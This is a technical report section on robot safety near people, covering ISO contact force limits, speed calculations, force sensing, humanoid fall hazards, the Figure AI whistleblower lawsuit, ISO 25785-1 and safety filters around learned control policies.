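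### Contact that may happen

Most robots that share a bench with people are too strong or too fast for Class I. ISO 10218-2 allows them to touch people under power and force limiting, which requires any contact to be too gentle to injure. The usual alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to the person and the robot slows or stops before contact. Because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a screwdriver, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and describes only applications as collaborative.

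The limits depend on whether the person can move away. In a transient contact, the robot arm bumps a forearm and pushes it aside, so the force rises and falls within a fraction of a second. In a quasi-static contact, the robot arm traps the forearm against the bench and can keep pressing. People tolerate a brief force better than a lasting one, so the limits for transient contact are typically twice as high.

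Each kind of contact has a force limit and a pressure limit. The force limit usually matters when a broad, padded surface hits someone, and the pressure limit usually matters when the edge of a tool or workpiece does. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 400 newtons per square centimetre when applied to a quarter of a square centimetre.

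ISO first published these limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) now covers them in Annex M, which is informative, meaning that it gives guidance but sets no requirements by itself. The annex on separation distances is normative, so makers who claim to follow the standard must apply it.

The pressure limits come from a study that the Mainz researchers completed in 2014. They pressed a flat metal surface of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges against different parts of the body to find the pressure at which pain begins. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, well below serious injury. But the standard covers only working adults. A home robot may also bump into a toddler or someone with brittle bones, for whom the limits may be too high.

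### How fast a robot may be moving when it hits someone

ISO/TS 15066 uses a simple model to work out how fast the arm may move without exceeding a force limit. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed per unit of compression.

Let m_R be the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, m_H the effective mass of the body part, and v the speed at which they approach each other. Their reduced mass is

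μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

If both can move freely, some of the robot's kinetic energy goes into moving the person along with it. Only the energy of their relative motion, ½μv², compresses the tissue. A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = kx and stores an energy of ½kx², which equals F²/(2k). At the moment of greatest compression the two masses move together, so all the energy of relative motion is in the spring:

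½μv² = F²/(2k)

Solving for the speed gives

v = F/√(μk)

The highest permitted speed at contact is F/√(μk), where F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part. For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 gives a transient force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 newtons per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 4 kilograms, μ is 3.64 kilograms and the speed limit is 280/√(3.64 × 25,000) = 0.93 metres per second. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kilograms, μ is 13.3 kilograms and the limit falls to 0.48 metres per second.

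The table adds the forearm, for which the specification gives 320 newtons, 40 newtons per millimetre and 2 kilograms. A forearm resting against a bench cannot move away, so m_H becomes so large that μ equals the robot's effective mass.

| Robot's effective mass | Chest | Free forearm | Forearm against a bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.79 m/s | 1.96 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| 4 kg | 0.93 m/s | 1.39 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
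| 20 kg | 0.48 m/s | 1.19 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

Making a robot lighter helps most when the body part it hits is heavy or trapped. A robot 20 times as heavy has to move only about 40 percent slower if the forearm it hits is free, because the forearm easily moves out of the way, but almost 80 percent slower if the forearm is trapped. The figures for the trapped forearm cover only the first impact. If the motors keep pushing afterwards, the quasi-static limit applies, which is 160 newtons for the forearm and 140 for the chest.

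These results show that a light, compliant body helps, but only up to a point. With the effective masses measured in the pendulum test, the formula allows AthenaZero to hit a chest at 1.96 metres per second and the Franka Research 3 at 1.01. A quarter of the mass allows about twice the speed, which makes a real difference to how much work a robot can do beside people. But a hand moving at 8 metres per second, the speed 1X lists for NEO, would need an effective mass below 50 grams to stay within the same limit. Any hand that can carry a saucepan is heavier than that, so at full speed even a very light robot needs a monitored limit or has to stay away from people.

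Carrying an object also lowers the robot's speed limit. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole payload. ARMADA's arm has 1.09 kilograms of moving mass, so with an empty gripper its effective mass is about 0.55 kilograms and its limit for contact with the chest is 2.4 metres per second. With a 1-kilogram object in the gripper, the limit drops to about 1.5 metres per second, a quarter of the arm's top speed.

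Padding also helps, and it is cheap. A foam cover as stiff as the chest halves the combined stiffness, which raises the speed limit for a 4-kilogram effective mass from 0.93 to 1.31 metres per second. The foam has to be thick enough to compress by 11 millimetres at 280 newtons, because once it can compress no further, the tissue absorbs the rest of the impact.

The formula ignores what the motors do during the collision, which is reasonable for the first blow because it is so short. The force peaks after a quarter of the spring's natural period, or (π/2)√(μ/k), which is about 19 milliseconds for the 4-kilogram robot and the chest. A safety controller that takes 10 milliseconds to detect the contact has only 9 left to slow the arm before that peak. Force sensing therefore mainly protects people from the push that follows the first blow.

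### Measuring force on cheap joints

Joint torque sensors and sensitive skins are two of the three main ways robots sense contact. A joint torque sensor is a metal part between the gearbox and the link that twists very slightly under load. Strain gauges measure the twist, so the reading includes everything that acts on the link and excludes friction in the gearbox. These sensors add cost to every joint. A sensitive skin, made of pressure pads or of electrodes that detect a nearby body, measures contact where it happens. The maker has to cover every surface that could hit someone, and the skin still doesn't cover objects the robot holds, such as a pan.

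Many cheap arms use the motor current instead, because the motor driver measures it anyway. A motor's torque is roughly its current i multiplied by a constant K_t, and the gearbox multiplies that torque by its ratio N. To find the torque with which the arm presses on a person, the controller subtracts what the arm needs for other purposes:

τ_contact = N K_t i − τ_gravity − τ_acceleration − τ_friction

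A controller can calculate the forces due to gravity and acceleration from the arm's position, motion and mass. Friction is harder to estimate because it changes with temperature, lubrication, load and wear. It also always opposes motion, so the controller cannot determine its direction when the joint is still.

Suppose a robot arm presses a person's forearm against a bench half a metre from the robot's joint. After the controller has subtracted gravity, the motor current indicates a torque of 30 newton-metres, but friction in the gearbox can hold up to 8 newton-metres. The arm may therefore be pressing with anything from 22 to 38 newton-metres, or 44 to 76 newtons. The 160-newton limit for a trapped forearm corresponds to 80 newton-metres, so the safety controller has to stop the arm when the current indicates 72, which gives up only a small part of the permitted force at this distance.

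Contact closer to the joint is harder to distinguish from friction. If the same forearm is 10 centimetres from the axis, 160 newtons produce only 16 newton-metres, and the controller has to stop the arm at 8 newton-metres. Ordinary changes in friction could then trigger a stop when nobody is near. An owner who tires of false stops may raise the threshold, which leaves the person with less protection than the specification suggests.

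Play in the gears adds another error when a joint reverses. The motor first turns freely through the gap between the gear teeth, so the current is low even if the link already rests against someone. When the teeth meet, the current jumps as it would in a collision. A controller can ignore such jumps for a few milliseconds after each reversal, but it would also ignore a real collision during that time.

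Low gear ratios reduce this problem. If friction in the joint is only 0.5 newton-metres, the controller can wait until the current indicates 15.5 of the permitted 16 newton-metres. Besides being less likely to hurt people, light, backdrivable arms therefore let their builders measure contact reasonably well without expensive sensors. The weakest combination is a cheap arm with a high-ratio gearbox and no torque sensors. A learned policy may compensate for such an arm's friction and backlash well enough to do the task, but a safety controller that relies on the same current still cannot accurately measure how hard the arm is pressing.

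A general-purpose controller also makes the gravity term harder to set, because that term depends on the load. An integrator who knows that an arm will lift 1.5-kilogram housings all day can enter that figure in advance, but a home robot may pick up a sponge and then a full saucepan. If the safety controller assumes an empty gripper, a 1.5-kilogram load looks like an unexplained force of about 15 newtons. The safety controller could use the policy's estimate of the load, but then an error in the policy would also distort the force limit.

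### What a certified arm monitors

The e-Series arms from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms for work beside people, show what a full set of monitored limits includes. They have 17 safety functions, which the company rates at PL d with a category 3 structure. Some are stops or signals to other machines. The rest limit the arm's motion and force:

| Safety function | Protection it offers |
|---|---|
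| Joint and tool position limits | Keep the arm out of areas where people may be |
| Joint and tool speed limits | Bound the speed at first contact |
| Momentum limit | Bounds the severity of a transient impact |
| Joint torque and tool force limits | Bound the push on a trapped body part |
| Power limit | Bounds how much mechanical work the arm does per second |
| Stopping time and distance limits | Bound how far the arm travels after a stop begins |

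The momentum limit is useful because speed alone doesn't determine the force of a blow. The same arm is more dangerous at 1 metre per second when it is stretched out with a heavy load than when only its wrist is turning. To enforce the stopping limits, the safety controller continually estimates how long the arm would need to stop and restricts its speed to keep the stopping time or distance within the set limit.

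All of these functions act on the arm's measured or calculated state, so such an arm keeps its monitored limits when a VLA model controls it. A builder who moves the same model to a bare arm made of hobby servos loses those limits, regardless of the model's success rate.

Even a complete set of these functions does not detect people or account for whether the gripper holds a sponge or a kitchen knife. The protection also depends on the settings. For example, a force limit of 150 newtons is below the quasi-static limit for the forearm but above the one for the chest. The arms belong to Class II because they can physically exceed these settings.

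### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against his former employer, the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleges that its robot could far exceed the contact limits and that the workplace lacked the safeguards to compensate. He filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

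The most detailed hardware allegation concerns an impact test in July 2025. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint's claim that the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

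If the number is right, lighter limbs alone could not solve the problem. In the contact model, force rises in proportion to speed but only with the square root of the reduced mass. To reduce the force by a factor of 20, Figure would have to cut the limb's speed by a factor of 20 or its reduced mass by a factor of 400. The practical remedies are slower and weaker drives, which would make the robot less useful, or a reliable, monitored speed limit near people. The robot also needs strength to be useful. Figure 02 can carry 25 kilograms, a weight of about 245 newtons, which is well above the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on a trapped chest.

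Other allegations concern unexpected motion. The robot that allegedly punched a refrigerator also narrowly missed an employee, according to the complaint. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) reports another allegation, that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. Figure's robots run on a VLA model called Helix, and Gruendel worried that the AI was unpredictable, according to Gizmodo. But the published accounts don't explain what caused either movement. The cause could have been a mistake by the learned policy, a broken encoder or an error in conventional code. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about learned control, even if they happened as Gruendel describes.

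Most of the allegations are about missing safeguards. Gruendel says that when he arrived he found no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for the robots. According to Mike Kalil, the complaint also alleges that the robots had no reliable way to sense people nearby, and that employees stood close to them without the required barriers, training or dependable emergency stops. Gruendel had pressed for an emergency stop, and Gizmodo says the company cooperated at first, then more or less abandoned the effort. *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* also reports a claim that safety meetings with the chief executive went from weekly to quarterly.

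The complaint alleges that Figure removed a physical safety feature because its chief engineer disliked how it looked. That would be a loss of protection similar to losing a hardware safety margin, but neither cost nor better control software would explain it. Gruendel also does not allege that the robot was dangerous because its body was cheap or imprecise. Together, the allegations describe a strong machine with too few independent layers of protection around it. They support the premise that nothing else made up for the danger in this workplace, but have little bearing on the premise that learned controllers let builders leave protection out.

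The coverage from late 2025 mentions no ruling, and Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case. A ruling might not settle how dangerous the robot was. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that one of the California statutes at issue protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Under another, a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that the robot can fracture a skull, and Figure could win by showing that it dismissed him for other reasons.

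## Robots that are not safe when switched off

Force limits, scanners and emergency stops mostly protect people by stopping the robot, which helps only if the stopped robot is harmless. A safe state is a condition that the robot can reach and hold without endangering anyone. An arm bolted to a bench usually reaches one as soon as its power goes off, but a humanoid balancing on two legs falls over and can injure people nearby.

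### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the motors lose power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Fixed arm with brakes | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | The brakes close and hold the arm | Falls |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | Slows under control, then the brakes hold it | Must reach a stable pose before the power goes off |
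| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | The motors hold it still | Stands for as long as its balance controller works |

A Category 0 stop is the simplest protection for a fixed arm because few parts have to work. In a typical arm, springs press the brakes closed and an electric current holds them open. The brakes close whenever that current is lost, whether someone presses the emergency stop, the computer crashes or a cable breaks. An engineer can list the parts involved, such as a relay and a brake at each joint, and look up how often each one fails.

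Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that stopping a walking humanoid can cause more danger than whatever prompted the stop. Adding brakes doesn't solve this. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, warns that designers must generally assume that a humanoid with locked joints is unstable.

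Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid stands with its joints locked and its centre of mass 0.8 metres above the middle of its feet, which are 25 centimetres long. To tip it over its toes, a push has to raise the centre of mass by √(0.8² + 0.125²) − 0.8 = 0.0097 metres. That takes 60 × 9.81 × 0.0097 ≈ 6 joules, which a bump from a trolley could easily supply.

A robot in mid-stride also has to lose its forward speed. In a simple model of walking, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moves at speed v can come to rest only by placing a foot v√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This spot is called the capture point. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.8 metres, it is 29 centimetres ahead, well beyond the toes of a foot directly under the robot. The robot has to take another step to stop, so a command to freeze would make it fall.

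According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, early versions of its humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller. Stopping when the signal is lost is good practice for a fixed arm, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to rest before losing power.

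Digit's onboard controller provides safety functions at Performance Level d (PL d), according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). That rating alone doesn't show how reliably Digit keeps its balance while stopping. Agility still kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

### The energy of a fall

A mass m that drops by a height h releases energy mgh. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules. The heaviest permitted Class I arm carries about 0.3 joules at its top speed, about 1,500 times less.

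In the table, each humanoid's centre of mass is assumed to be at half its height and to drop all the way to the floor. The average comes from Prather and Keller, whose study group used a database of more than 160 models.

| Robot | Mass | Drop | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I arm at its limits | 10 kg | none | 0.3 J |
| Sprout | 22.7 kg | 0.54 m | 119 J |
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 0.66 m | 227 J |
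| Humanoid in the example | 60 kg | 0.80 m | 471 J |
| Average humanoid | 66 kg | 0.82 m | 528 J |

Agility's Digit 5 humanoid, unveiled in September 2026, can carry 50 pounds (23 kilograms), according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Held a metre above the floor, that load adds about 220 joules to the robot's potential energy.

How much of the energy reaches a person depends on where the person is. As a rough model, treat the 60-kilogram robot as a stiff, uniform pole of length L = 1.6 metres that pivots at its feet. When it has tipped by an angle θ, its top moves at

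v = √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

and strikes like a free mass of m/3, or 20 kilograms. If an adult stands 0.8 metres away, the top reaches the adult's chest at θ = 30°, moving at 2.5 metres per second. The contact model in ISO/TS 15066 allows a 20-kilogram mass to hit a chest at only 0.48 metres per second, so the robot is about five times too fast. By the time the pole reaches the floor, where a toddler might be sitting, its top is moving at 6.9 metres per second.

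The robot may also come to rest on the person. If its upper body lies across someone's chest, it presses with half its weight, about 290 newtons, which is more than twice the 140 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on a trapped chest. Switching the robot off doesn't help, because an unpowered humanoid can't lift itself off the person.

These figures are calculated, not measured. A real humanoid bends at the knees and hips as it falls, which may soften the blow or change its direction. The contact limits also come from work on robot arms, and Prather and Keller write that nobody yet knows what limits would suit a humanoid. They propose a test in which engineers make the robot fall and record the impact forces. Even if the pole model overstates the energy reaching a person by a factor of ten, a fall would still deliver far more energy than a bump from a weak arm.

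### When balancing becomes a safety function

If a humanoid loses its balance while someone is close enough for it to fall on them, the risk of injury rises immediately. Keeping the robot upright is then a safety function, even if its maker designed the balance controller only for walking. If that controller is a learned policy, as on the Unitree G1, the safety system includes a learned policy. Prather and Keller also conclude that balance is a safety function, whatever kind of controller provides it.

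The usual way to protect people from a bad policy is to cut the robot's power. On a fixed arm, a safety controller can do this without any information about the task. A humanoid can fall when its power is cut, so something has to keep it balanced while it stops. If only the learned policy can do that, the safety controller has to rely on the same policy it is meant to protect people from.

The conclusion doesn't apply where a fence keeps everyone out of reach. A fall there damages only the robot and its surroundings, so balance is part of the robot's task rather than a safety function. A builder can also narrow the safety function from "never fall" to "never fall on a person". A learned policy could then do the walking, while a separate conventional controller takes over for a short final movement such as a crouch.

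That would be an improvement, but the second controller has to start from whatever position the policy has left the robot in. If the pole in the example is already leaning 5 degrees, it reaches the adult 0.8 metres away in about 0.8 seconds and the floor in about 1.2. The second controller has to detect the problem, take over and change the course of the fall within that time. It also needs working motors and a correct measurement of the robot's tilt, which it may share with the policy.

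People fall too, and a 60-kilogram person releases about as much energy in a fall as a 60-kilogram robot, which is a fair objection to demanding that humanoids never fall. But people are softer than metal or hard plastic, and they usually try to catch themselves and avoid landing on a child. Whether humanoids would be acceptable by the standard of human falls depends on how often they fall near people and how well they control the fall.

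Performance levels are poorly suited to grading balance. A robot that falls once in 1,000 hours has a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour, ten times too high even for PL a, the lowest level. But the rate would change with the floor, the load and how often people bump into the robot, and the robot may fall without any part having failed. Prather and Keller therefore recommend also measuring how often a robot succeeds in defined situations, much as carmakers analyse hazards that arise without a fault. They add that complex algorithms, including conventional predictive control as well as learned policies, make the risk harder to understand. A balancing robot would need an unusually reliable controller in any case, so learning makes an existing problem worse.

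### Ways to make a fall less dangerous

Prather and Keller suggest classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | All power goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | It looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 3-1 | It can do this even after losing its main power source |
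| 4 | It always moves so that a failure or power loss endangers nobody |

The scale is useful, but a robot's grade is the highest level it can manage. A Level 3 robot may still drop like a Level 0 robot if its battery fails, so a buyer would need to know which faults the grade covers.

**Wheels.** The most dependable solution is a base that stays upright without power. BSI's *Driverless industrial trucks and their systems* describes ISO 3691-4 as a standard for trucks with at least three wheels that remain stable when the power is off. If the 60-kilogram robot had a wheeled base extending 30 centimetres to each side and a centre of mass 0.5 metres high, tipping it would take about 49 joules, compared with 6 for the humanoid with locked joints. It could still tip over while holding something heavy at arm's length. A robot that balances on two wheels doesn't have this stability. Wheels also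 need fewer motors than legs, so the wheeled body is cheaper as well as safer. It is less useful, though, because it can't climb ordinary stairs.

Digit 5 uses new sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Agility's Pras Velagapudi told MIT Technology Review that the idea behind an earlier version was to give the robot a set time to reach a safe state, during which it might put down its load and go down on all fours before switching off. If this lowers the centre of mass from 0.8 metres to 0.3, the motors absorb 294 of the 471 joules of potential energy before the power goes off. The robot is also much harder to tip over on all fours.

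Crouching takes more strength than standing. If a 60-kilogram robot crouches with its knees 30 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, each knee has to hold roughly 60 × 9.81 × 0.3 / 2 = 88 newton-metres, while almost straight legs need far less. A policy that compensates for a worn knee motor could therefore keep the robot walking normally until it has to crouch, and then it would collapse. Cheap robots can still have strong motors, since the G1's strongest joint produces 120 newton-metres. They are more likely to lack the second encoders that would reveal a fault and a separate computer for detecting people. Agility uses NVIDIA's IGX Thor platform for that detection.

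A crouch that takes 1 kilowatt for 2 seconds uses 2,000 joules, or 0.56 watt-hours, a few percent of what a phone battery holds. Storing that much energy is cheap, but reliably getting it to the joints after a fault is expensive, because it may take separate wiring, a second power supply and motor drivers that keep working. A builder who is cutting costs has good reason to leave these out, because the robot does its daily work equally well without them. Even a complete backup supply protects only against power loss and doesn't correct a policy that has misjudged a step.

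Light robots have a strong advantage because they release less energy in a fall and usually cost less. Sprout would release about a quarter as much energy as the 60-kilogram robot, although its 119 joules is still almost 400 times the energy of the Class I arm. Padding is of limited help because it would need to be thick. In the example of the adult standing 0.8 metres away, the padding must absorb about 42 joules of relative motion between robot and chest. To do so without exceeding 280 newtons, it would have to compress by at least 42/280 = 0.15 metres, even if it pushed back with constant force. An airbag could do that, but it adds parts and needs a sensor to trigger it in time. Prather and Keller suggest airbags, soft contact points and overhead gantries in hazardous areas, and note that all but two makers, 1X and Clone, covered their humanoids in metal alloys, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

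Keeping people at a distance with a fence works for any robot, however cheap, and doesn't depend on the balance controller, but it removes most of the reason for building a humanoid. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said in a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure.

Without a fence, the robot has to react before a person gets close enough for it to fall on them. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed. Suppose the 1.6-metre robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and 1.5 seconds to crouch, and the person walks toward it at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 2.7 metres in that time, so the robot has to start reacting when the person is 4.3 metres away. A circle of that radius covers about 59 square metres,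 roughly three times the area of Diez's enclosure if his figures are in feet. People may walk through the circle, but the robot stops working whenever they do, and its sensors have to be reliable enough to detect them every time.

*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on safety equipment outside the robot, including a handheld pendant that lets a person stop it. Sensors elsewhere in the building could also detect someone hidden from the robot behind a shelf. Both give earlier or additional warnings, but the robot still has to keep its balance while it responds.

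### ISO 25785-1

Existing standards mostly assume that a robot stays upright without actively balancing. According to the trade body MTA's summary of the case for a new standard, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, on personal care robots, doesn't apply to industry. Prather and Keller found one safety standard whose scope doesn't exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1, but its stability requirements cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base.

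ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 to close this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* gives its scope as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The definition includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, with any number of arms.

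The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or shop. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, such as a remotely steered humanoid, which can fall just as hard as an autonomous one. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into finished applications.

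In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that the committee's consultation had begun. The wider ISO vote and final approval were still to come and normally take more than six months, so makers of balancing robots had no finished ISO standard to follow in December 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, dates the start to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean completion in mid-2028. Automation World reported in July 2025 that completion was expected within four years, or by mid-2029. A European adoption project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. China is drafting its own humanoid standards.

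The main disagreement is over how much the standard should prescribe. Novanta wants it to define safety outcomes and let makers choose the technical means, partly because AI-driven control is changing quickly. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, likewise told MIT Technology Review that he wants to standardise the goal, not the way to reach it. But the IEEE report's chapter on stability, which Vicentini co-wrote, argues that loose requirements such as "fit for the safety goal" are not enough for humanoids, and that standards should also include criteria for validating control, sensing and motion planning directly.

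The two positions are compatible if the standard sets a precise goal, such as the greatest force a falling robot may exert on a person, and a test for it. A maker could then meet the goal with a learned policy, a conventional controller or a wheeled base. But Prather and Keller found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids, and they caution that a robot may pass a set of tests and still fail in real work. Their proposed tests include pushing a standing robot, walking it over uneven ground and loading it with different weights. There are far more possible combinations than anyone could test, so they also want a measure of stability that the robot can monitor while it works, so that it can slow down or crouch before it starts to fall.

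## Adding a separate safety controller around the learned policy

A cheap body does not make a robot less safe overall if another layer makes up for the protection the body has lost. A builder can try to supply that layer by putting a small conventional controller between the learned policy and the motors, and treating every command from the policy as possibly dangerous. Engineers then have to certify only the controller, which they can specify in writing, review line by line and test. The policy can be as large and as hard to interpret as the builder likes.

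A separate safety controller can stop the robot, hand control to a simpler program, or adjust the learned policy's commands. Each option requires more knowledge of the robot and its surroundings than the one before it.

### Stopping the robot

A safety-rated monitor compares a measurement with a fixed limit and cuts the power or applies the brakes when the measurement exceeds it. To enforce a limit of 0.25 metres per second whenever a scanner detects someone within two metres, the monitor needs only the scanner's signal and the joint speeds. This safety chain has so few parts that builders can reach PL d with equipment already on the market. For a fixed arm with brakes, such a monitor is enough to protect against many bad commands.

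The drawback is lost work. The monitor can't detect whether the policy was about to slow the robot down, so it stops the robot every time it exceeds the speed limit. If an arm makes 400 moves an hour and one in a hundred briefly exceeds the limit, someone has to restart it four times an hour and will soon want to raise the limit. Builders can avoid most of these stops with an ordinary software cap at, say, 0.22 metres per second. The cap needs no safety rating, because the monitor still enforces the limit of 0.25 metres per second if the cap fails.

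A separate safety controller also needs hardware that the cheapest arms often lack, such as brakes, second encoders and drives with a reliable power cut-off. Many hobby servos contain their own position controller, so the safety controller can do little except disconnect them, which makes the arm drop.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a simplex design, the learned policy does the normal work, and a decision program switches to a simpler backup controller when the policy brings the arm too close to danger. Cutting the power is a poor response when the arm is carrying a pan of hot oil, so the backup might only slow the arm smoothly and keep the pan level. According to Hess and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, recommends a similar arrangement of monitor and backup.

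The difficult part is deciding when to switch. If an arm is moving towards someone's hand at 1 metre per second and is 5 centimetres away, a backup that needs 10 centimetres to stop it can no longer prevent contact. The decision program has to switch before that point, so it needs the backup's stopping distance for every position and speed. After the backup has moved the arm to safety, the policy may also drive it straight back, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Letting the backup run for a minimum time reduces this chattering but leaves less time for the task.

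Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a test of the wider approach, carried out for Hitachi. The German institute trained a simulated arm by trial and error to move a cube while a worker entered its space in various ways. It then added several checks on the policy's inputs, operation and outputs. Over 10,000 simulated scenarios, each check made the arm safer, and the full set worked better than any single check. The checks sometimes intervened when the policy would have finished safely on its own. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no rates, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

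### Adjusting the policy's commands

A safety filter changes a command only when it would take the robot out of a set of safe states, and then by as little as possible. Suppose an arm moves at speed v straight toward a hand at distance d and can brake at a rate of at most a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the distance left over is

h = d − v²/(2a)

The arm can still stop in time as long as h ≥ 0, and the positions and speeds that satisfy this form the safe set. The filter keeps the arm in the set by enforcing

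dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Even if the arm always used the full allowance, h would follow h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. A function h is a control barrier function if the robot always has some command that satisfies the condition.

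To apply the condition, the filter has to turn it into a limit on the command. If the hand is still and u is the arm's commanded acceleration toward it, then d falls at the rate v, and

dh/dt = −v − vu/a

Substituting this into the condition gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table shows the limit for an arm moving at 1 metre per second, with a = 5 metres per second squared and α = 2 per second, the values Hess and colleagues use in their example.

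| Distance to the hand | h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0.90 m | +4.0 m/s² |
| 0.60 m | 0.50 m | 0 |
| 0.35 m | 0.25 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 0.10 m | 0 | −5.0 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy commands a constant speed, the filter changes nothing until the hand is 60 centimetres away. It then slows the arm gradually, whereas a simple switch would do nothing until 10 centimetres and then brake as hard as possible. On an arm with several joints, the filter finds the joint commands u that minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² while satisfying the condition. For many robots, a computer can solve this in about a millisecond.

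Finding a suitable h for a complicated robot is hard. A predictive safety filter avoids some of the difficulty by searching at every step for a sequence of commands that ends in a safe stop. If the policy's command would leave no such sequence, the filter changes it. In the example by Hess and colleagues, the filter looks 1.5 seconds ahead, so with braking at 5 metres per second squared it can't allow speeds above 7.5 metres per second. The search takes longer than the barrier calculation, and on a complex robot it may not always finish in time.

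### When the brakes are weaker than the filter assumes

At 1 metre per second, an arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 0.10 metres to stop. If a worn joint limits braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, the arm needs 0.14 metres. When that arm starts full braking 0.10 metres from a hand, it reaches the hand at √(1 − 2 × 3.5 × 0.10) = 0.55 metres per second. This happens even though the filter's software has no error and its proof is still correct for an arm that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The guarantee therefore depends on the weakest braking the body will ever deliver, which is harder to know for a cheap body.

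A barrier filter can also hide the wear. If the hand is visible from far away, the filter in the table slows the arm so early that it never needs to brake at more than about 1.3 metres per second squared, which the worn joint can easily do. But if the hand first appears 12 centimetres away, a healthy arm can stop 2 centimetres short of it, while the worn arm hits it at 0.40 metres per second.

A builder who allows for wear by assuming the worn braking rate from the first day loses only 16 percent of the arm's speed. The highest speed from which an arm can stop within a distance d is √(2ad), where a is the braking rate. For 0.10 metres, that is 1 metre per second at the original rate and 0.84 at the worn one. A daily test stop would show whether the arm still brakes at the worn rate or better.

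The distances grow once people move and the controller takes time to react. If a hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the controller needs 0.1 seconds to react, the healthy arm travels 0.20 metres before it stops and the hand travels 0.48, so the filter has to act when the two are 0.68 metres apart. With the worn joint, that distance rises to 0.86 metres, an increase of 18 centimetres, compared with 4 when the hand is still.

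### Filters on vision-language-action models

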